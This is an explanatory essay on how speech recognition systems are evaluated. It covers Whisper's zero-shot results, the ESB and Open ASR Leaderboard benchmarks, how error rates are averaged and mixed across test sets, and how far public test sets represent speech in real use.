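OpenAI's Whisper made zero-shot testing prominent in speech recognition. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts of uneven quality. They then tested it on established datasets without using any of those datasets' training material.

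Radford and colleagues argued for zero-shot testing by comparing models with people. By 2021 the best error rate on clean LibriSpeech was 1.4%, far below a reported human rate of 5.8%. On other datasets, however, models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person. They suspect that LibriSpeech scores measure different abilities in models and people, because the models were trained on hundreds of hours of similar recordings and people have not had that practice. In a zero-shot test the model has not been trained on the dataset either, so its position is closer to a person's.

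The paper uses two measures of robustness. It defines overall robustness as average performance across many datasets, and takes effective robustness from Taori and colleagues, with LibriSpeech as the standard test. For the main comparison the researchers did not need a fitted line. If two models have the same standard score x, the prediction β(x) is the same for both and cancels out:

[shifted score of model 1 − β(x)] − [shifted score of model 2 − β(x)] = shifted score of model 1 − shifted score of model 2

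They therefore chose a version of wav2vec 2.0 with the same LibriSpeech error rate as Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 is a network that first learns from unlabelled audio, and this version had further training on transcribed LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives some of the word error rates, in per cent.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (clean) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0% |
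| LibriSpeech (other) | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 7.7 | 3.9 | 49.4% |
| TED-LIUM | 10.5 | 4.0 | 61.9% |
| Common Voice | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9% |
| Switchboard | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51.2% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 | 54.3% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61.2% |
| Average of all 13 sets except LibriSpeech (clean) | 29.3 | 12.8 | 55.2% |

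The 55.2% is the mean of the 13 separate reductions. The wav2vec 2.0 figures are close to those of the LibriSpeech model that Likhomanenko and colleagues trained. The scoring rules differ, so the match is only approximate, but a different kind of network trained on the same transcripts had much the same weaknesses.

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 score equally on LibriSpeech, but only wav2vec 2.0 was trained on it. Its 2.7% error rate probably overstates its general ability, which makes Whisper's effective robustness look larger. Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect in image recognition, where models not trained on the standard dataset followed a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy on new images. Whisper's lead in overall robustness does not depend on the choice of standard test. It made less than half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on most of the other datasets.

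A small part of Whisper's lead may come from scoring. Radford and colleagues wrote their own program for normalising transcripts and refined it by looking for harmless differences that raised Whisper's error rate. Because this could favour Whisper, they compared the program with one from another research group. The two had similar effects on most datasets, but on the *Wall Street Journal*, CallHome and Switchboard, their program lowered Whisper's error rate noticeably more than other models'. It ignores, for example, the difference between "you're" and "you are", and between "sixty-eight million dollars" and "$68 million".

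The experiment cannot show which of Whisper's properties produced the improvement, since Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in architecture and in the amount and variety of their training data. A second experiment better isolates the effect of the amount of data. The researchers trained the same medium-sized network on random samples of Whisper's data of different sizes, so each sample should have had roughly the same mixture of sources. The average English error rate was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours, 14.4% with 13,600, 10.9% with 54,500 and 9.9% with the full 681,000. More data evidently helped a great deal at first, but the last twelvefold increase lowered the error rate by only one percentage point.

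The Whisper paper has *robust* in its title, and others have since applied the word to the model without saying which kind of robustness they mean. A survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), calls Whisper "inherently robust" to background noise, accents and speaking styles, and cites its zero-shot results. Those results measure how well the model transfers to new datasets and can't show whether its performance stays stable as each of these factors varies. Radford and colleagues did test noise directly, by adding the sounds of a pub to LibriSpeech recordings. They found that Whisper did better than 14 other models once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 10 dB, though many of those models did better than Whisper in very light noise.

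### Two multi-dataset benchmarks

Radford and colleagues chose their own datasets. Shortly afterwards, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022), a fixed selection of eight English datasets. These cover audiobooks, sentences from Wikipedia, the European Parliament, TED talks, podcasts, company earnings calls and meetings.

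ESB lets developers train on each dataset's own training recordings, so it is not a zero-shot test. They must use the same architecture and procedure throughout, and may not add special processing for any one dataset. A high score therefore shows that one architecture and procedure work in many domains, which is a weaker result than one trained model doing so. In a comparison that Gandhi and colleagues call fair, systems that followed these rules came within 2.6 points of the best systems tuned to a single dataset.

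ESB also counts punctuation and capital letters. If the reference is "Yes, Anna called." and the output is "yes anna called", normalised scoring finds no errors. ESB treats the comma and the full stop as separate words, so the reference has five words. It counts two substitutions for the missing capitals and two deletions for the missing punctuation, for an error rate of 80%. Gandhi and colleagues defend this by arguing that financial and legal transcripts need correct formatting, but formatting probably matters much less to someone dictating a search query.

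The Open ASR Leaderboard, also on Hugging Face, uses many of the same datasets but scores them differently. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leaderboard compared 86 systems from 26 organisations on 12 datasets on 27 March 2026. It has separate tracks for short and long English recordings and for five other European languages. The maintainers normalise all transcripts with rules close to Whisper's, which remove punctuation, capitals and fillers. The ranking therefore cannot help someone who needs good punctuation or a linguist who wants every hesitation transcribed.

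Developers submit a model with the scripts to run it, and the maintainers check the results on their own machines before adding them to the leaderboard. Nvidia had 18 models on it in March, more than any other organisation, and three of the paper's nine authors work there. The published scripts let outsiders check how each model was scored, but they do not remove the company's influence on the choice of datasets.

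### How the average weights the test sets

The leaderboard ranks systems on short English recordings by the unweighted average of eight word error rates, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of earnings calls from SPGISpeech. Weighting by duration instead would give SPGISpeech alone 58% of the total weight. Gandhi and colleagues, who also used equal weights, say they had no fair way to choose other weights.

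Weighting the eight test sets equally gives some kinds of speech more weight than others. Two of the sets come from LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobooks, and two more, SPGISpeech and Earnings-22, consist of earnings calls, so audiobooks and earnings calls make up half of the score. Casual telephone conversation like that in Switchboard has no weight. ESB had already left Switchboard out of its main score because researchers have to pay for it.

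The test sets with the highest error rates have the most influence on the average, because the same relative improvement removes more percentage points from them. In Whisper's 2022 results, for example, removing a tenth of the errors on headset recordings of meetings would lower the error rate there by 1.69 points and the average over eight test sets by 0.21 points. Removing a tenth of the errors on clean LibriSpeech would lower the average by only 0.03 points. A developer who wants to climb the ranking therefore has more to gain from meetings than from audiobooks. This is probably desirable, though nobody chose the weights for that reason.

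The ranking also depends on the track. The next table gives average word error rates for five of the systems in March 2026.

| System | Short English | Long English | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42 | 9.73 | 3.83 |
| Nvidia Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 11.2 | (English only) |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 7.32 | 2.67 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21 | 8.34 | 3.23 |
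| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 11.2 | 4.81 |

Cohere's system led on short recordings. ElevenLabs' system ranked seventh there but led the other two tracks. Nvidia's system was well ahead of Whisper on short recordings and level with it on long ones. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that performance on long recordings may depend more on how a system divides up the audio and handles hesitations. Someone choosing a recogniser for hour-long interviews would do better to start from the long-recording results than from the headline ranking.

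### Whether the gaps at the top mean anything

Cohere's score was 5.42%, followed by 5.47% for Zoom Scribe v1 and 5.52% for IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B. A gap of 0.05 points is about five errors in 10,000 words. Because the score averages eight test sets, Zoom could have matched Cohere by lowering its error rate on any one of them by 0.4 points. On the three hours of TED talks, that would mean about 110 fewer errors if the speakers average 150 words a minute.

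Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that the phrase "state of the art" suggests more than a slightly better average. Readers may also expect the leading model to win on most tasks, by a meaningful amount, and to keep its place if the tasks change a little. He tested these expectations on ten leaderboards, including this one as it stood on 30 October 2025, when the top two systems were 0.11 points apart. For systems A and B, with A ahead on average, he takes the difference on each test set d:

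δ(d) = WER of B on d − WER of A on d

From these differences he calculates an effect size (their mean divided by their standard deviation), a win rate (the share of test sets on which A is better) and a breakdown point (the smallest share of test sets whose removal would eliminate A's lead). He sets the thresholds at 0.2, 60% and 20%, respectively. The following results are for the 190 possible pairs among the top 20 systems, compared on eight test sets.

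| Test | A fails if | Share of pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | its mean lead is at most 0.2 standard deviations | 30.0% |
| Win rate | it wins on four or fewer of the eight sets | 34.7% |
| Breakdown point | removing a single set wipes out its lead | 32.1% |
| At least one of the three | | 45.8% |

A model can lead on average because of a single test set. Suppose A beats B by 2 points on meetings and by 0.1 on three other sets, but loses by 0.2 on the remaining four. A's average is 0.19 points better, a larger gap than that between any two adjacent systems in the top four in March. The effect size is about 0.25, enough to pass. But A wins on only half of the sets, and without meetings its average would be worse than B's.

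Oh also applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks for consistent differences between paired scores, and found a significant difference in only 9% of pairs of systems. The test has little power with eight datasets, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two systems are equally good. In the usual two-sided test, a system that wins on seven datasets still misses the 5% level if its one loss is larger than three of its wins.

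These results do not show whether Cohere's lead in March was real. Oh's snapshot is five months older, and he points out that a narrow lead can be solid if a system wins by a little on almost every test set. Checking this would require both systems' scores on each of the eight sets. Until someone does, it is safer to say that Cohere ranked first on this average than to call it the best English recogniser. The two-point gap between Cohere and Whisper Large v3 is much less likely to depend on one test set, since the score on that set would have to change by 16 points to close it.

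Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, but objects to claims of general superiority based on them. The averages of the first ten models lie within 0.63 points of each other, so a developer who needs a reasonable English recogniser could choose among them by speed or price.

### Why researchers use the method

Running existing models over many test sets requires no training and little computing time. The eight sets for short English recordings contain about 172 hours of audio. At the speeds that Srivastav and colleagues measured, Whisper Large v3 would transcribe them in roughly 70 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 in about three. Outsiders can also test commercial systems that are available only over the internet.

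A shared leaderboard also makes results comparable by giving every system the same recordings and scoring rules. This addresses Shah and colleagues' complaint that researchers each pick their own datasets. Users who care about one kind of speech can sort the systems by their results on a single dataset. But users have to trust that developers kept the test recordings out of training, which the maintainers say they cannot guarantee.

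The strongest reason to use natural recordings is that they combine several difficulties. In the CHiME-6 dinner party recordings, people talk over each other at some distance from the microphones while someone cooks. Whisper's error rate was 25.5% on these recordings and 2.7% on clean audiobooks. A researcher could add kitchen noise, echo and a second voice to audiobook recordings one at a time, but the separate increases in error may not add up to the increase from all three together, and the speech would still be read aloud. The weak link that Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural robustness is another reason not to assume that artificial tests can replace natural recordings.

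## What clean, noisy and extreme error rates leave out

When a recording combines noise, echo and a second voice, it is hard to trace a recogniser's errors to any one of them. Likhomanenko and colleagues divided their social media videos into clean, noisy and extreme subsets and published an error rate for each. Those rates don't necessarily show how well each model handles noise, because the recordings may also contain echo or a second voice.

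### What the labels mean

The clean, noisy and extreme labels apply only to Facebook's in-house dataset, which the paper calls Robust Video. Its test set contains 18.8 hours of clean video, 19.5 hours of noisy video and 37.2 hours of extreme video. The paper does not break down error rates this way for any of the public datasets.

Likhomanenko and colleagues describe the extreme subset only as the most "acoustically challenging" of the three. That could mean loud music, a distant microphone, an echoing room, heavy audio compression or several of these at once.

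Other Facebook papers from the same period use the same labels for video test sets, which may or may not contain the same recordings. By the counts in *Training ASR models by Generation of Contextual Information* (Singh, Okhonko and colleagues, 2019), the extreme videos average about 21 seconds, compared with 55 for the clean and noisy ones. The paper calls its extreme set "more acoustically and phonetically challenging". The word "phonetically" suggests that accents or unclear pronunciation, as well as noise, made the speech harder to recognize. *From Senones to Chenones* (2019) uses almost the same phrase for its noisy set, rather than an extreme one.

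Singh, Manohar and colleagues (2020), in *Large scale weakly and semi-supervised learning for low-resource video ASR*, labelled Dutch and Romanian videos clean, noisy and extreme, in order of increasing acoustic difficulty. They describe the extreme sets as "extremely noisy conditions", which suggests that the labels track noise. But their best Dutch baseline had an error rate of 23.6% on the clean videos and 23.3% on the noisy ones, and two other Dutch baselines also did slightly better on the noisy set. If the noisy videos were noisier, something else, such as harder vocabulary, must have made the clean ones equally difficult.

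The "clean" and "other" labels in LibriSpeech don't identify the cause of errors either. *Librispeech*, the paper that introduced the collection, ranked the audiobook speakers by the error rate of a recogniser trained on *Wall Street Journal* readings. It labelled the half with lower error rates "clean" and the rest "other", so a speaker could end up in "other" because of a cheap microphone, an accent or a mumbling delivery.

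### Two models that tie on clean videos

Two models in the 2020 study, one trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and the other on telephone conversations, show how little the labels explain. The error rates below are percentages from the May 2021 version of the paper and differ somewhat from those in earlier versions.

| Training data | Language model | Clean | Noisy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
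| LibriSpeech | none | 28.5 | 37.6 | 50.3 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | none | 28.8 | 33.8 | 44.7 |
| LibriSpeech | from video transcripts | 21.5 | 29.5 | 40.2 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | from video transcripts | 24.6 | 29.9 | 41.3 |

Without a language model, the two speech recognizers perform almost equally on the clean videos, but the telephone model is 3.8 points better on the noisy videos and 5.6 points better on the extreme ones. Its training calls contain hesitations, interruptions and a narrow band of frequencies, and probably more background noise than audiobooks do. Any of these could have helped it with the harder videos, as could having more than twice as much training material.

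To improve the audiobook model, a developer would need to know which of these mattered. Adding noise to the audiobooks would help little if the model's main weakness was conversational speech.

Adding a language model takes the audiobook model from 5.6 points behind the telephone model on the extreme videos to 1.1 points ahead, without changing how it processes the sound. Perhaps much of its deficit came from informal wording, which the telephone model had learned from thousands of hours of conversation. But a language model also helps to fill in words that noise has made unclear, so the improvement doesn't rule out noise as the original cause.

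### Noise training and the extreme subset

Likhomanenko and colleagues also trained the joint model further on altered copies of its own training recordings. Each recording had a 40% chance of getting a background sound, at a signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 40 dB, and a 20% chance of getting the echo of a real or simulated room. In separate runs, they trained the joint model further on small amounts of Facebook video. The next table gives the error rates without a language model.

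| Model | Clean | Noisy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 16.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| Joint model + noise and echo | 15.6 | 21.5 | 32.7 |
| Joint model + 10 minutes of video | 15.5 | 21.6 | 31.3 |
| Joint model + 1 hour of video | 14.0 | 19.2 | 28.3 |
| Trained only on 5,000 hours of video | 14.6 | 19.1 | 27.9 |

Training with noise and echo lowered the error rate on the extreme videos by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. On the CHiME-6 dinner parties, the same training lowered the error rate from 56.9% to 51.7%. It removed about 9% of the errors there, compared with less than 1% on the extreme videos.

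If noise and echo of the kind used in training were the main difficulty in the extreme videos, the two gains should have been more similar. Much of their difficulty may therefore come from other things, such as accents, slang or people talking over one another. This also fits the results from ten minutes of real video, which helped about as much as noise training on the clean and noisy videos but eight times as much on the extreme ones.

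This is only a suggestion, however. The background noise in the extreme videos may be louder than any in the altered recordings, or of a different kind, in which case the training would have failed even though noise was the main problem. Ten minutes of video also contain real noise along with Facebook's typical speakers, wording and transcription habits, so that result doesn't isolate a cause either. The researchers also used software to enhance the dinner party recordings before recognition, which complicates the CHiME-6 comparison.

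Errors in the reference transcripts could also limit the gains. Transcribers are likely to make more mistakes on the hardest videos, and a recogniser that gets those words right is marked wrong. Even the model trained on 5,000 hours of video has an error rate of 27.9% on the extreme subset. The "extreme" label isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Measuring the noise level in each video, or labelling its main difficulty, would help.

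### An error rate as a mixture

The problem is a general one, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each utterance in a subset has exactly one main difficulty, or factor, such as babble (other people talking in the background) or echo. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the errors made on the utterances with each factor, N₁, N₂ and so on their reference words, and N the total number of words. The pooled word error rate is then

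WER = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / N = (N₁/N)·(E₁/N₁) + (N₂/N)·(E₂/N₂) + … + (Nₙ/N)·(Eₙ/Nₙ)

Each term is a factor's share of the words, w, multiplied by the error rate under that factor, e:

WER = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The total therefore depends on both the recogniser's error rates and the test set's shares. The invented figures below show two recognisers with opposite weaknesses.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
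|---|---|---|
| Error rate in babble | 10% | 34% |
| Error rate in echo | 34% | 10% |
| Test set with half babble, half echo | 22% | 22% |
| Use with 20% babble, 80% echo | 29.2% | 14.8% |

On the even mix, both recognisers have an error rate of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 34 = 22%. In a building where 80% of the speech echoes, A's error rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 34 = 29.2%, about twice B's 14.8%. A buyer who saw only the 22% error rates would have no reason to prefer either recogniser.

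The tiny gain from noise training could also combine a larger gain on echoing videos with a small loss elsewhere. Suppose a fifth of the words in the extreme subset were in echoing videos, and the training lowered the error rate there by 5 points but raised it by 1 point everywhere else. The total would change by 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 points, which matches the change in the table. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published rates are as consistent with a substantial improvement on echo as with none.

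### Why three totals are not enough

With several subsets, it is sometimes possible to work backwards from totals to causes. If A scores 22% on the even mix and 29.2% on the 20:80 mix, its error rates for babble (b) and echo (c) must satisfy

0.5b + 0.5c = 22

0.2b + 0.8c = 29.2

The only solution is b = 10 and c = 34. We can solve for these values because there are as many totals as unknown error rates, the shares are known and differ between subsets, and each factor is equally harmful in both subsets.

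It no longer works with four factors and three subsets. In the next invented example, the analyst knows each factor's share in every subset.

| Factor | Share of clean | Share of noisy | Share of extreme | C's error rate | D's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 40% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Echo | 10% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| Unfamiliar accent | 10% | 20% | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Phone codec | 40% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 2% |

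Recognisers C and D have the same published error rates: 15% on clean speech, 23% on noisy speech and 30% on extreme speech. But C does worst on echo, so its developers should probably train it on recordings from large rooms, while D does worst on accents and needs training data from a wider range of speakers. The developers couldn't learn this from the three published rates alone.

With eight factors, there are eight unknown error rates but still only three equations. Determining them all would take at least five more subsets with suitably different mixes of factors. The three known error rates do set some limits, since an error rate can't be negative. If half the words in a subset with a 30% error rate come from echoing recordings, the error rate for echo can't exceed 60%, but that leaves a very wide range.

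An analyst can't even write down the equations for Facebook's videos, because the shares are unknown. The harm each factor does also probably varies between subsets. Music is probably louder in an extreme video than in a clean one, so eight factors across three subsets could mean 24 different error rates.

### Difficulties that occur together

The analysis so far assumes that each utterance has only one difficulty, but real recordings often have several. Eight factors that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations, and each combination may have its own error rate. The mixture formula still holds if each combination is treated as a separate group, but the three overall error rates then summarize up to 256 unknown rates.

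*Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) played recorded speech through a loudspeaker in real rooms and captured it with distant microphones. Its recogniser's error rate was 9.3% on the original audio and 19.0% on the distant recordings without added noise. Of the background noises then played in the room, babble raised the error rate most. Recordings with babble also contained the effects of the room and the distance, so an analyst couldn't attribute their errors to babble alone.

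If the harm from two factors simply added up, an analyst could measure each separately and predict the combination. The interaction measures how far this fails:

interaction = WER(noise and echo) − WER(noise only) − WER(echo only) + WER(neither)

The interaction between noise and echo is zero if together they raise the error rate by the sum of their separate increases, and positive if they raise it by more. *Multichannel Online Dereverberation based on Spectral Magnitude Inverse Filtering* (2018) gives indirect evidence of a positive interaction. It tests two methods of removing echo from recordings at different noise levels. Both lowered the word error rate more when the noise was loud than when it was faint, and the paper concludes that echo harms recognition more in combination with noise than alone.

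Sometimes one factor almost completely hides another. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), a recogniser's error rate on 500 echoing utterances rose from 8.0% to 31.0% when the researchers added white noise at 10 to 15 dB. They point out that the second figure is of little use for measuring the effect of echo, because noise now causes most of the errors. Someone who saw only that figure and knew that the recordings came from echoing rooms might well attribute the errors to echo.

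### Averages over datasets and bad tails

An average over datasets has the same limitation. Each dataset's error rate is a mixture of factors, so the average is a larger mixture, in which a factor's weight is its average share across the datasets. If the error rate for each factor stays the same, an average misses the error rate in use by

WER in use − benchmark average = (u₁ − w₁)e₁ + (u₂ − w₂)e₂ + … + (uₙ − wₙ)eₙ

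where u is a factor's share in use and w its weight in the average. For recogniser A, echo's share goes up by 30 points and babble's goes down by 30, so the error rate rises by 0.3 × 34 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 points. For B it falls by the same amount.

Researchers rarely choose these weights on purpose. Likhomanenko and colleagues weight the three video subsets equally, although the extreme subset contains about half the hours. This gives the joint model an average error rate of 23.8%, whereas weighting by hours would give about 26.0%. The error rate across all of Facebook's videos could differ from both figures, since it depends on how common each kind of video is on the site.

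An average can also hide how errors are spread across recordings. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which concerns dictation, gives the example of eleven sentences of similar length with an error rate of 9%. One word in eleven might be wrong throughout, or one whole sentence might be missing while the rest is perfect. The missing sentence needs only one correction, rather than small ones everywhere, but the user may not notice it because the remaining text reads well. The high percentiles that Aksënova and colleagues want researchers to report would distinguish the two cases.

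The recordings a system transcribes badly may all come from the same people or places. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) warns that a system's overall error rate can improve while it remains unreliable for one group of speakers or one recording condition. If a group supplies 5% of the words, its error rate could double from 20% to 40% and add only one point to the overall rate. A slight improvement for everyone else would hide that increase. The researchers therefore treat the word error rate as the start of a diagnosis and record each utterance's errors, speaker and topic.

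### When coarse rates are enough

These objections are strongest when someone wants to repair a recogniser or use it on a different mix of speech. Coarse rates can work very well for ranking systems on a fixed mix. The May 2021 version of the 2020 study reports results without a language model for eight models: five trained on one public dataset each, the two joint models, and the one trained on Facebook's videos. In 27 of the 28 pairs of models, the same model is better on the clean, noisy and extreme videos alike. The exception is the audiobook and telephone models, which are 0.3 points apart on the clean videos.

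This agreement supports the use of averages. In each of those 27 pairs, one recogniser is better on all three subsets, so it would still be better however the subsets were weighted. But the eight models differ greatly in quality. Among recognisers as closely matched as those at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard, opposite weaknesses like A's and B's could more easily decide the order.

Coarse rates are also good enough for tracking progress on one test set. Training the joint model on one hour of video lowered its error rate on the extreme subset from 32.9% to 28.3%, and training it on 100 hours lowered the rate only a little further, to 26.8%. A manager deciding how much video to have transcribed could learn a lot from these figures without knowing what makes the videos difficult.

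*VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests whether recognisers get items such as file paths and web addresses exactly right. It states that the word error rate "remains useful for broad transcript quality", but in its comparison the system with the lowest word error rate got these items right 7.2 percentage points less often than the best system, whose word error rate was 1.5 points higher. Someone dictating commands to a computer would probably choose the system with the higher word error rate.

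Researchers can also publish a breakdown of errors alongside the overall error rate. *SCRIBE* (2026), a method for evaluating recognisers of Indian languages, divides the errors in ordinary words, punctuation, numbers and names by the same denominator, so the four rates add up to a single figure. The same could be done for echo, babble and accents if the recordings had labels for them.

The case for coarse error rates still depends on the test recordings resembling the speech that the system will transcribe. Facebook could check this for its own videos by counting how many of a random sample of uploads resemble the clean, noisy and extreme subsets. This is harder for a hospital or bank that relies on public test sets, which may contain hardly any speech like that of its patients or customers.

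## How far public test sets cover speech in use

A varied collection of public test sets doesn't necessarily represent speech in use, but researchers usually cite the number and variety of the datasets to support the assumption that it does.

### What a representative sample needs

The phrase "representative sample" is ambiguous. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, writing in 1979 and 1980, found six uses of it, including praise with no reasoning behind it. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) builds on their work and stresses the contrast between a miniature and coverage. In a miniature, each group has the same share of the sample as of the population, while coverage only requires every relevant group to appear. A test set with equal amounts of dictation, meetings and phone calls covers all three, but it is a miniature only of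 a workplace that uses them equally.

To estimate an error rate in use, researchers have to say which speech they mean, draw recordings from it so that each has a known chance of selection, and weight the results by those chances. If recording i has probability πᵢ of selection, Eᵢ errors and Nᵢ reference words, then

estimated WER in use = 100 × (E₁/π₁ + … + Eₙ/πₙ) / (N₁/π₁ + … + Nₙ/πₙ)

Suppose a bank receives 9,000 routine calls and 1,000 calls about fraud, all of similar length, and transcribes 100 of each. If a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong in the routine calls and 30% in the fraud calls, the error rate across the sample is 20%. But each routine call in the sample represents 90 calls and each fraud call represents ten, so the weighted estimate for all 10,000 calls is 12%. Transcribing equal numbers gives the bank good coverage of the rarer fraud calls, and weighting corrects for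 their overrepresentation in the sample.

This calculation is impossible for datasets that researchers chose because they could download them. Nobody knows how likely a given piece of speech was to be included, and a private medical consultation had practically no chance. Weighting cannot make up for the absence of speech that had no chance of selection. The population's distribution is also unknown, and without it, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative.

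### Uses of speech recognition

Aksënova and colleagues, who all worked at Google, listed uses of speech recognition based on their experience building recognisers for many products. The next table compares their list with the eight test sets for short English recordings on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The matches are approximate and based on Srivastav and colleagues' descriptions of the test sets.

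| Use | Typical speech | Leaderboard test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | One person, fairly slow, aware of the device | None |
| Voice search and control | Short requests with many names and times | None |
| Voicemail, speeches and audiobooks | One person, more natural than speech to a device | LibriSpeech (two sets), TED-LIUM, VoxPopuli |
| Conversations and meetings | Several people, with hesitations and interruptions | AMI; in part SPGISpeech and Earnings-22 |
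| Podcasts, films and television | Often several people, with music or sound effects | GigaSpeech, in part |

None of the eight sets consists of people talking to a machine, although dictation and voice assistants are among the best-known uses of speech recognition. People talk differently to machines. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, cite an experiment in which a classifier distinguished speech to Amazon's Alexa from speech to another person with 81% accuracy. Two of the eight sets come from audiobooks, but Aksënova and colleagues note that few real systems have to transcribe audiobooks, because the text already exists.

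Aksënova and colleagues write that a benchmark becomes more representative as it covers more of these uses and more of the variation within each. Their list doesn't include how common each use is, so readers can use it to see that a benchmark lacks dictation, but not to decide how much weight dictation should have.

### What the common test sets contain

The next table describes ten English test sets. *MDM-ASR* (2026) tests a recogniser on four of them. A dash marks a detail that neither that paper nor Srivastav and colleagues give, though the datasets' own documentation may include it.

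| Test set | Source | Speaking style | Microphone | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | Read | Volunteers' own | Volunteer readers |
| Common Voice | Sentences read for the collection | Read | Volunteers' own | Volunteers |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | Prepared | — | Conference speakers |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | Prepared | — | Speakers in the Parliament |
| SPGISpeech | Earnings calls | Prepared and spontaneous | — | — |
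| Earnings-22 | Earnings calls | Prepared and spontaneous | — | People from companies around the world |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | Read and spontaneous | — | — |
| AMI | Meetings | Spontaneous | Headset and distant | Meeting participants |
| Switchboard | Phone calls on set topics | Spontaneous | Telephone | Strangers |
| CallHome | Phone calls | Spontaneous | Telephone | Mostly relatives |

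The same test set can give very different error rates depending on which of its recordings researchers use. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) cites error rates on AMI of 29.6% for headset microphones and 52.0% for a set of eight distant ones. Recognisers have improved since, but a score on AMI still means little unless the researchers say which microphones they used.

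Szymański and colleagues complain that the benchmarks include almost no non-native speakers, that they contain very unequal numbers of utterances by men and women, and that most of the available spontaneous conversations were over 20 years old in 2020. Earnings-22 partly fills the first gap with a wide range of accents, but only in speech about company finances.

Practical considerations decide much of what gets into a benchmark. The leaderboard's maintainers include at least one dataset with a non-commercial licence in each track, to make it less likely that companies have trained on all the test data. This is sensible but unrelated to how closely the recordings resemble speech in use. *ASR in German* sought as many and as varied datasets as possible, but stopped adding them because converting the different transcript formats had become too tedious.

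Some collections are also easier to recognise than the recordings they come from. To make the German audiobook corpus HUI, its creators aligned text and sound with a speech recogniser and discarded the sentences it could not align. This kept the sentences most likely to cause recognition errors out of the test set. Four of the six models in *ASR in German* had their lowest error rate on HUI.

### Why a second audiobook corpus adds little

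*ASR in German* reports results on 13 public datasets, splitting one in two because part of it is speeches by Angela Merkel. The best model's error rate ranged from 1.9% on HUI to 32.0% on German TED talks, and the weakest model's ranged from 6.0% on a set of clearly spoken short sentences to 47.8% on the TED talks. A single error rate for "German speech" would be almost meaningless given this range.

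According to the paper, four of the 13 datasets come from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers record out-of-copyright books. The researchers expect these four to overlap heavily but did not measure the overlap. The best model had error rates between 1.9% and 4.3% on all four, and its average over the 14 test sets is 11.0%. Counting the four LibriVox sets as one would raise that average to 13.1%.

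A simple model shows how little related datasets add. Suppose each dataset's error rate differs from the rate in use by some amount with variance σ², and that these differences have a correlation of ρ. The average over k datasets then has variance

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

This is the variance that k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] unrelated datasets would give. With ρ = 0.8, four datasets give the same variance as about 1.2 unrelated ones. The 0.8 correlation is invented but plausible for four datasets of volunteers reading old books.

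Averaging over unrelated datasets has a limit too, because it reduces only the errors that vary from one dataset to the next. If all the public datasets leave out private and commercially sensitive speech, they share an error b, and the expected squared error of the average is b² plus the variance above. Adding more such datasets reduces the variance but not b².

### Public scores beside call-centre conversations

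Szymański and colleagues, most of whom worked at the call-centre software company Avaya, compared three commercial recognisers on public and private telephone speech. Their private set contained 50 call-centre conversations, with 2.2 hours of actual speech. For legal reasons, they could not release the recordings or name the systems. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

| System | Call centre | Switchboard | CallHome |
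|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 10.2 | 15.9 |

The best published error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, and the paper concludes that real error rates are much higher than people think. But the 5% and 16.5% figures come from different recognisers and procedures as well as different speech. Published systems usually received recordings already cut into stretches of speech and often used a language model fitted to the dataset, whereas the commercial systems had to find the speech in five-minute recordings and relied on general language models. These differences probably explain much of why the commercial systems made about twice as many errors as the published ones even on the public sets.

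It is fairer to compare the same system across columns. Error rates on the call-centre conversations were 6.3 to 7.8 points higher than on Switchboard, but only 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than on CallHome. Both are public sets of phone calls, and no one could have known in advance that CallHome, which consists of calls between relatives, would give almost exactly the right error rate for call-centre conversations while Switchboard would give one that was far too low.

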